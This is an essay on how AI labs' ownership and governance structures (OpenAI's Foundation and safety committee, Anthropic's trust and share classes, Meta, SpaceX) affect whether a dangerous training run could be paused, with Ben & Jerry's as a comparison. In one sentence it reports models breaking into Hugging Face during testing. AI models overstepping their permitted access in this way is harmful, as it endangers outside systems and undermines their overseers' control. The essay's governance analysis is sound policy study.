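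Founders also have more money at stake than anyone else. Musk's stake in SpaceX, excluding shares he has yet to earn, was worth about $640 billion at the expected offering price. A pause that lowered the share price by 10% would cost him $64 billion on paper, and a permanent halt would also prevent him from earning the 302 million shares tied to data centres in space. An independent director of Microsoft might lose a few hundred thousand dollars from a 10% fall. Musk may be too rich to care about the loss, but his financial incentive is to continue development.

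Zuckerberg's and Musk's actions so far give limited support to the hopeful view. Zuckerberg defied the market to spend more on a technology he believed in. Musk called for a pause in 2023 while he was setting up a lab that would have to catch up with its rivals. xAI restricted Grok's image tools in January 2026 because governments with legal power over the company had objected to sexualised pictures of real people, and shareholders' votes played no part.

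At a widely held company, one person's view is less likely to decide whether development stops or continues. If the evidence of danger became strong enough to convince most well-informed people, Microsoft's or Amazon's directors could act on it even if the chief executive disagreed. At Meta and SpaceX, the evidence would have to convince each company's controlling shareholder, who might be persuaded sooner than a board would or might never be persuaded.

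SpaceX's charter lets Class B shares pass to family members and certain trusts without losing their ten votes each, so Musk's heirs could one day decide whether its lab stops development, even if they have never worked in AI.

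## A nonprofit as parent: OpenAI

OpenAI's parent, the OpenAI Foundation, is a nonprofit corporation whose legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It has no shareholders and its directors choose their own successors, so nobody can inherit control of OpenAI or buy it on a stock exchange. The directors could therefore halt the lab for a year without facing the kind of shareholder vote that might remove an ordinary parent company's directors.

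A nonprofit cannot pay profits to owners, so it cannot raise money by selling shares. OpenAI began in 2015 on donations, which soon fell far short of what large models cost. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. It capped their returns, reserved any further profit for the nonprofit, and warned them that the mission would come before profit. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole organisation, and its directors had no duty to increase investors' profits, as TIME explained in 2024. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, could not vote for directors.

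Since a nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its directors, state attorneys general supervise it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". An attorney general supervises many other charities, and is more likely to examine a large transaction than the timing of a training run.

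### Four days in November 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three independent directors, who held no equity, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive.

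Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In sworn testimony (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he described writing a memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. The directors had asked for supporting screenshots, and Sutskever got most of them from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

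On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its announcement was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement included no examples. The board named Murati interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned from the company that day.

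Murati then pushed for Altman's return, and on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, Good Morning America reported. Microsoft also offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff.

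On Monday most of the staff signed a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the board resigned. More than 750 people eventually signed, according to AIChief, and OpenAI had 770 employees in total, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. Murati, the source of much of the evidence against Altman, signed first. Sutskever also threatened to leave and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal, according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*.

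The directors agreed on Tuesday night to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member.

### Why the directors gave way

According to Sutskever's testimony, executives warned the board during the crisis that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. The reply shocked many people, but it follows from the structure, because directors who owe their duty to a purpose can let a company fail if its survival no longer serves that purpose.

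OpenAI's failure would not have stopped its work, because Microsoft supplied its computers and had a licence to much of its technology. OpenAI's staff could have carried on at Microsoft much as before, whereas DeepMind's founders, when they considered leaving Google, would have had to abandon their models and code. At Microsoft, OpenAI's staff would have worked under directors elected by ordinary shareholders, with no nonprofit above them. Toner testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" on how best to pursue the mission, according to California Insider.

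Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the board's handling of the dismissal was "amateur city" (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). He said he had wanted to help the directors keep control of their employees, because a mass departure would have hurt both companies. Whatever he intended, Microsoft's job offer made it safe for every employee to defy the board.

Many employees also held equity in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion, and the crisis threatened to greatly reduce its value. The directors gave them little reason to accept that loss. They published no evidence, and even the interim chief executive they had chosen was asking for it.

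A board that paused a dangerous training run might keep the support of more of its staff, because they would not lose a popular leader and the directors could show researchers the test results that worried them. But if the pause were long enough to threaten the value of employees' shares, a rival with spare chips could make the same offer that Microsoft did.

### Whether the dispute was about safety

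OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

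OpenAI never released the full report, and the directors who commissioned it held their seats under the agreement that brought Altman back. But Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, supports its main finding. She told the Wall Street Journal that the firing "wasn't about AI safety" and blamed a lack of trust (Fortune, 2023).

Others think safety was part of the reason. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who once taught Sutskever, said people like Sutskever wanted to spend significant resources on safety and people like Altman did not, according to Fortune (2024). Gioino also writes that the board reportedly acted partly over safety concerns. In court, Elon Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues it did not need one. David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk about nonprofits, said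 a board could not accept such conduct if it had happened, according to Piedmont Exedra.

The two explanations overlap. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors who stop believing what the chief executive tells them about a model's tests cannot judge whether the model is safe, even if they do not object to any particular release.

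Still, there is no public evidence that the directors were trying to stop a specific model. The episode is better evidence about what happens when a nonprofit board dismisses a popular chief executive than about what would happen if it ordered a pause.

Toner and McCauley (2024), the two independent directors who had left the board, wrote in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for regulation. They had joined OpenAI hoping that its structure could be a blueprint for other companies. They have an obvious interest in blaming the structure for a decision they handled badly, and a better-prepared board might have held out. But the pressure they describe has grown. In autumn 2026 OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, more than seventeen times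 the $80 billion of 2023, so investors and staff would have much more to lose if the board got in the way.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI and was one of its main early donors. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, arguing that they had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the reversal of OpenAI's for-profit conversion, and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts. OpenAI replied that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company.

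The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had assisted in a breach (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it, saying the evidence for it was so substantial that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

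The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. It also shows how hard it is for a private person to enforce a nonprofit's mission, even for a wealthy past donor like Musk. For now, the attorneys general of Delaware and California are mostly responsible for enforcing it.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The 2023 crisis started OpenAI's effort to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024 and worked with Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. Under pressure from both, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge.

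The restructuring, which took effect in October 2025, turned the for-profit business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The two states recorded OpenAI's promises in similar terms, but the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is more detailed.

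The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors through special Class N shares. The memorandum describes only the power to appoint as "sole", so other shareholders may also have some power to remove directors, but they could not choose the replacements. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or, with narrow exceptions, create shares that carry a vote for directors. An investor who bought every share on offer still could not install a board that opposed a pause.

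The company's charter also requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues" and to ignore the financial interests of stockholders. If a six-month delay for safety reasons would cost $20 billion in sales, they would have to disregard that loss, while a director at another public benefit corporation would have to weigh it.

Leaving profit out of the decision would not necessarily lead to a pause. A director could argue that a less careful rival might reach artificial general intelligence first if OpenAI waited, or that sales pay for safety research. The rule allows both arguments because they are about the mission, and both favour continuing for much the same reasons as a concern for profit would.

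The rule also depends on what counts as a safety issue. It covers everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. For example, if managers want to cut two weeks of testing to meet a launch date and treat this as a scheduling decision, the directors may never apply the rule to it.

### What the safety committee can stop

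When OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. That September, Altman left the committee and the board gave it oversight of model development and deployment. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

The 2025 memorandum confirms that the committee can require safety measures as well as halt a release. LAist quotes Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, who expects the committee to have a "pretty active role". Kolter testified that nobody at the company pushed back when the committee formally requested its two delays. The committee could request them without dismissing anyone, which may be why they caused no revolt. The delays may also have been short or had little effect on the company. Neither Kolter nor OpenAI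 has said how long they lasted.

The committee's power over training is less clear. The memorandum expressly mentions halting a release, but not halting a training run or stopping employees from using a model. It does promise the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety actions, and the committee's oversight covers development as well as deployment. Read broadly, these terms could cover the decision to start or continue a dangerous training run. The answer is in a contract between the Foundation and the company, which OpenAI has not published. This matters because a model can do harm before there is a release to halt. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during testing.

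The committee also depends on the board that created it. The memorandum does not prevent Kolter from being replaced as chair, as long as his successor is not on the company's board. The Foundation must tell California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent. A board that wanted a more compliant committee could probably get one by replacing the committee's members, without changing its formal powers.

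### Directors on both boards

Taylor chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, and Altman and most of the Foundation's other directors sit on both. If the company's board rejected a pause, nearly all the Foundation directors deciding whether to overrule it would already have voted on the pause as company directors.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about the two delays is some evidence that it has. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final agreement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she thinks directors who serve on both boards will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

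In July 2026 two more people joined both boards, according to the OpenAI Foundation: David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. Both companies are OpenAI customers and appear in its marketing. Under the memorandum, a majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's own board decides who qualifies. Directors on both boards must also take yearly training in their duties to each. A company employee, the chief compliance officer, helps teach them how to put the mission before the business.

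The Foundation has its own financial interest in OpenAI, a stake worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. If a long pause cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion, twenty times the minimum it had said it would spend in the next year. Its grants go to causes such as curing diseases and helping society cope with AI. A conscientious director might oppose a pause to protect those grants, even without caring about investors' profits.

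Under the old structure, the nonprofit would also have received money if OpenAI succeeded, but only after investors had reached their caps. Now its wealth rises and falls with the share price. It could reduce the conflict by selling shares without giving up control, which comes from the Class N stock rather than the size of its stake.

### What the Foundation can find out

The Foundation's directors work part-time, and in September 2026 there was no public sign that they had staff to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had not yet appointed a chief executive. At Musk's trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. Taylor replied that the company does the research and "ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so his answer may not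 cover everything the Foundation does, but the description is still odd because a Foundation committee can halt the company's products.

The Foundation could change this without asking for a donation. Under the memorandum, the company must give it staff, technology and other support free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it reasonably needs. The Foundation could therefore demand a team of engineers to repeat the company's safety tests. Employees on loan might worry that contradicting their managers would hurt their careers, so an outside team would be better, and the Foundation can afford to hire one.

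People outside OpenAI know even less. The company has published neither the committee's contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines its powers. It promised a public report on its mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain wanted that report to explain when the committee had delayed models and what it had known before the Hugging Face breach. Senior managers also meet California's attorney general every quarter, but neither side publishes what they discuss.

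### Kolter and Christiano

Kolter is the main safeguard against the overlap between the boards. He sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything the company's directors receive, including any extra information on safety. But if managers do not tell those directors about a warning, this arrangement does not guarantee that Kolter will hear of it.

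The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who also joined the Safety and Security Committee. He can observe meetings of the company's board but cannot vote. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the standard method of training models from human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government on testing AI models.

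Christiano is an unusually independent choice. He had warned that humanity could soon lose control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026). He can also interpret a safety evaluation without the company's help. He remains a government adviser, but because of the appointment he will stay out of all model evaluations there, as well as anything to do with OpenAI.

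Kolter and Christiano alone cannot outvote the rest of the Foundation's board. They have a better chance on the committee, which had three other members in late 2024. If those three still serve, Kolter and Christiano need only one of them for a majority to halt a release. That director would also sit on the company's board and would have to help stop a product the company was counting on.

### The postponed share listing

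In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing, and in August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027. Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. He said that the company had work to do on safety and that a 10% chance of killing everyone by the end of the decade was unacceptable, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). In late September he said that OpenAI would not list until it could make "confident safety decisions", as Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) reported.

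Altman argued that going public at such a time could push the company to put investors' expectations ahead of safety, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026). The charter already forbids the company's directors from doing that. If Altman is right, the rule does not fully protect them from investor pressure, perhaps because a falling share price also affects staff, lenders and customers.

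While OpenAI stays private, it has no daily share price, but it still needs to raise money. It lost $39 billion in 2025, and in autumn 2026 it was seeking at least $30 billion more from private investors. These investors cannot elect directors, but they can decline to invest in the next round. That would hurt OpenAI because its losses are so large, particularly if a pause had also reduced its sales.

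OpenAI had not amended its charter by September 2026, and no change to the Foundation's powers ahead of a listing has become public. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to weaken its Class N rights. During that time the attorney general could hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement because the structure was putting off buyers.

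A listing could also make the Foundation's powers easier to check. American securities rules generally require a company to file its most important contracts with its prospectus. If those include the agreement with the Safety and Security Committee, people outside OpenAI could see whether it lets the committee stop a training run.

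## Trustees who can overrule investors: Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic

OpenAI has a nonprofit above it because it began as one. A company can also create a mission guardian by giving some of its investors' usual powers to people the investors did not choose. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, know of only two companies that chose to do this while taking money from investors whose profits the guardian might sacrifice. They are Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker that the consumer goods group Unilever owned for 25 years.

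Shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors, which pushes a board to put shareholders' financial interests first, as Anthropic pointed out when it announced its trust in 2023. Anyone appointing trustees to overrule investors has to decide which of these powers to take away from shareholders. Trustees may give way whenever a decision is expensive if investors can still remove them, but if nobody can remove them, their mistakes are hard to correct.

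### A guardian inside Unilever

By 1999 Ben & Jerry's share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and buyers were interested. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and, to close the deal, agreed that a largely independent board would protect the social causes Ben & Jerry's was known for.

Unilever owned every share in Ben & Jerry's but filled only two of the board's eleven seats, one of them with the subsidiary's chief executive. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine, not Unilever, could remove one of them.

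Unilever ran Ben & Jerry's finances and operations and appointed its chief executive, who had authority over all the staff. The independent directors were responsible for the "social mission" and the "essential integrity" of the brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way they reasonably thought would damage that integrity. At an AI lab, a similar board might be able to veto a model's release while the parent company controlled the engineers, the chips and the press office.

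The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades. In 2008 the chief executive wanted to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected, and by their account Unilever dropped the plan. At times the directors considered suing Unilever for breaking the agreement, but did not do so until 2022.

### The decision on Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. From about 2014, campaigners pressed the board to end sales in the territories Israel has occupied since 1967. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took up the issue. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it ran out at the end of 2022.

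Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the territories while still selling in Israel. The directors wanted the announcement not to mention staying in Israel, but the chief executive added a promise to stay "through a different arrangement". The directors told NBC that Unilever had violated the acquisition agreement.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, Zinger sued, and Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion. Fried and Reiter count these losses as a cost of having guardians. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss.) But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week, which could explain much of the fall. New York's pension fund, one of the sellers, held only $111 million of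 stock in a company worth about $150 billion. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but by then his £50 billion bid for part of the drug company GSK had also failed. The dispute clearly hurt Unilever, though probably by much less than $10 billion.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring to him the rights to run the business in Israel and the territories under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. He no longer needed a licence from Ben & Jerry's, so the directors could not stop him by withholding one. They sued Unilever the next month. In December Unilever settled that case too, agreeing to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. The directors sued again in 2024, claiming that Unilever had blocked the donations and the company's statements on Gaza.

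Unilever got around the directors' veto without dismissing any of them, by moving the disputed business out of their control. Similarly, if an AI lab's safety board refused to release a model, the lab's parent company could try to license the model to another subsidiary and release it from there, unless the board's veto also covered transfers.

Unilever also controlled who ran the company. Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing the chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the brand's political activism (Fortune, 2026).

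In December 2025, Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees on the board. The former directors are challenging the changes in court, and Magnum has said it will appoint a new independent chair. If Magnum wins, a parent company will have used new eligibility rules to remove directors it supposedly could not remove.

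Fried and Reiter argue that the directors exceeded their mandate. The social mission had concerned issues like sustainable farming, and the company's articles required it to be nonpartisan. But the articles also commit the company to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", which Mittal could reasonably have read as covering the West Bank. A written mission broad enough to last for decades can usually be read in more than one way, and a lab's commitment to benefit humanity is even broader.

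### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees, in 2023, two years after the Ben & Jerry's dispute over Israel. The company chose the first five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares, so a pause that hurt the share price would not directly cost them money. A trustee who wanted to keep the post would mainly need the other trustees' support.

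In January 2026 only three of the trust's five seats were filled. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, works in global health. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former judge of California's supreme court, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was an original trustee but had left. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, describes the trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees with these backgrounds may judge executives well, but they would need help to judge whether a model's test results justified stopping a training run.

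Under an agreement with the company, Anthropic's trustees may request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Anthropic may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid work clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

The trust has the same purpose as the company, so the trustees must weigh stockholders' financial interests along with the public's interests. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they don't have to ignore profit on safety questions, and in a close case they could lawfully decide that a pause would cost too much.

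### Four seats out of seven

The trust gained its seats on the board in stages. Under the company's earlier charter, described in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the last stage would begin in May 2027 or eight months after the directors determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. In February 2026 the company raised $30 billion in one round. According to Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, the trust's appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

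Fried and Reiter list the four directors who then held the trust's seats: Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, technology executive Jay Kreps, and Daniela Amodei. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president, a co-founder, and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the trustees and the founders disagreed about a pause, the trustees might be able to count on only three of the seven votes, unless they were prepared to remove Daniela Amodei from the board.

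When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official under Donald Trump, according to KSL. Neither is an AI researcher. Anthropic also put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee that nominates directors, which gave her more influence over who joins the board. Nasdaq allows this because an independent trust elects most of Anthropic's board, making it a controlled company.

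### The founders' share

Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of stock, which separate voting power from financial stake more thoroughly than the share structures at Meta or SpaceX do. The table combines descriptions by NDTV Profit and thezvi.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
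| E | Employees other than founders | On certain special matters only | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, from a single share | None |
| N | Business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | None |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share. Four founders can therefore decide the election of the three directors the trust does not choose, and most other shareholder votes. Each founder owned slightly less than 2% of the company in early 2026, and around 243 million ordinary shares in September.

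Unlike Musk, whose power at SpaceX comes from shares he owns, Anthropic's founders have power that doesn't depend on their shares. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports, and can do so without losing any votes. Anthropic also can't dilute their votes by issuing more stock, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. That should make it easier for them to accept a pause that lowers the share price, though the charities they have promised to support would receive less.

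The Class F share lapses after most of the founders have left, but published accounts differ on when. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the founders' control ends once Founder LLC has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* puts the end about three years after the number of founders still with the company drops below three.

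Ordinary shareholders would then decide who fills the seats the founders had controlled, and the trust would keep electing the majority of the board. Directors would also serve staggered three-year terms, with only about a third facing election in any year. Investors angry about a pause therefore could not quickly replace even the directors they were entitled to choose.

### How the trustees could force a pause

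If the trustees believed a training run was dangerous and Dario Amodei refused to stop it, they could ask for the test results and take their concerns to the directors they had elected. Four directors could order a halt. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them, apparently without giving a reason, and the new majority could dismiss Amodei as chief executive.

Anthropic's trustees have few options between persuading the board and replacing it. OpenAI's safety committee can hold back a single model without removing anyone, but the trustees have no published power to do that. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day matters. It expected trustees to concentrate on extreme events, for example by making sure that executives had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before racing to release them.

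Fried and Reiter found that, apart from protections for the trust's own voting rights, the pre-listing charter let the trust veto only changes to the company's stated public benefit. The trust was entitled to five days' notice of certain major transactions. If Anthropic moved a disputed model to another company, as Unilever did with its Israeli business, the trustees might have less than a week to replace enough directors to stop the transfer.

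Outsiders cannot easily make the trustees act. The company can go to court to enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, but a member of the public who thinks the trustees are neglecting a danger cannot. Because the trust is not a charity, no attorney general supervises it the way two attorneys general supervise OpenAI's nonprofit.

### Who can end the trust

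Anthropic's lawyers designed three ways to change the trust. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the stockholders. They could also agree on one with the company's directors, but that option ended when the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this third method a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch".

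Anthropic did not say in 2023 how large a majority stockholders needed to amend the trust's terms, only that the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early criticism posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. According to charter details that have since emerged, holders of 75% of the voting power could amend the terms until November 2025, not counting non-voting preferred stock or the trust's own shares. An alternative method required majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. Since November 2025, the threshold has reportedly been 85%.

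The share classes in Anthropic's prospectus change who can reach the 85% needed to end the trust. If the founders' 50.1% of votes counts here as it does in other votes, all other shareholders together have only 49.9%, so outside investors could not end the trust even if they all agreed. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the remaining votes.

thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would mean they don't need outside investors' votes. That would make sense if the employees' Class E shares, which vote only on special matters, carry many votes on overruling the trust. Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most would have the most say over whether the trust survives.

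In May 2026, Fried and Reiter expected a share listing to dilute the founders and make it easier for other investors to remove the trustees, but Anthropic did the opposite. Other investors cannot use the failsafe without the founders, who may be able to use it on their own, though people still describe it as protection for investors.

### What the trustees have done so far

The trust's best-documented acts are its appointments to the board. Its trustees also reportedly advised Anthropic on the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills that the company gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. That suggests management consults the trustees on at least some important releases. It doesn't show that the trustees can stop a release, because executives who already favour limiting one have no reason to resist advice to do so.

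In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its safety policy. It had previously promised to pause work on a model it classed as dangerous, but it now said it would not pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. The trustees did not publicly object. They may have been persuaded that pausing while competitors continued would achieve little, or they may have argued against the change in private and lost.

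No trustee or trust-appointed director is publicly known to have forced a pause on an unwilling management.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies do not develop and deploy it responsibly. It says it tries to reduce these risks but cannot promise success, and that it "cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

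Anthropic also tells investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, and that its decisions may conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests". This warning would help the directors defend a pause. Unilever's shareholders brought a class action claiming that the company had misled them about the risks of its dispute with Ben & Jerry's, but a court dismissed the case because they had not shown that Unilever meant to deceive them. Anthropic's shareholders would find a similar claim harder to make, because the company warned them before they bought stock that it might forgo profit.

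According to Zvi Mowshowitz, though, the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to develop better AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. A shareholder who opposed a pause could quote these passages to the board, which would have to explain why it was now willing to fall behind.

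### Too much or too little

Fried and Reiter argue that mission guardians can go too far, whereas most critics expect them to give in. Nobody can measure how much good a trust does for humanity, so nobody can tie a trustee's pay to it. If investors also cannot remove the trustees, neither pay nor the fear of dismissal holds the trustees to a sensible view of their job. They may cost investors a great deal and still set back their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

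They count Ben & Jerry's as one example, since Zinger can now sell the ice cream for as long as he likes. Their other example is OpenAI's 2023 crisis, which endangered investors' money. Many of the researchers who cared most about safety left afterward. They conclude that investors take a serious risk if they have no way to remove guardians, and that a kill switch like Anthropic's reduces that risk.

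The opposite fear goes back to a 2017 article by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a company refuses to run a polluting factory. Its shares are worth $100 each, but would be worth $120 if the factory ran. A buyer offers $110. A small shareholder who hates pollution knows that one sale will not decide the outcome, so he takes the money. If most shareholders do the same, the buyer wins control and opens the factory, although most of the old owners wanted it shut. Hart and Zingales called this "amoral drift".

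A buyer could not take over Anthropic this way, because its public shares don't carry control. But *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a 2025 survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic may not be well suited to ensuring safety. Both companies need enormous sums from investors and depend on employees who own equity. The survey calls these employees "superstakeholders" and says they will tend to care more about profit than the mission. Pressure from investors and employees can make a guardian's legal powers too hard to use, even when those powers remain intact. The survey concludes that drift towards profit may be "inevitable".

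### What three companies can show

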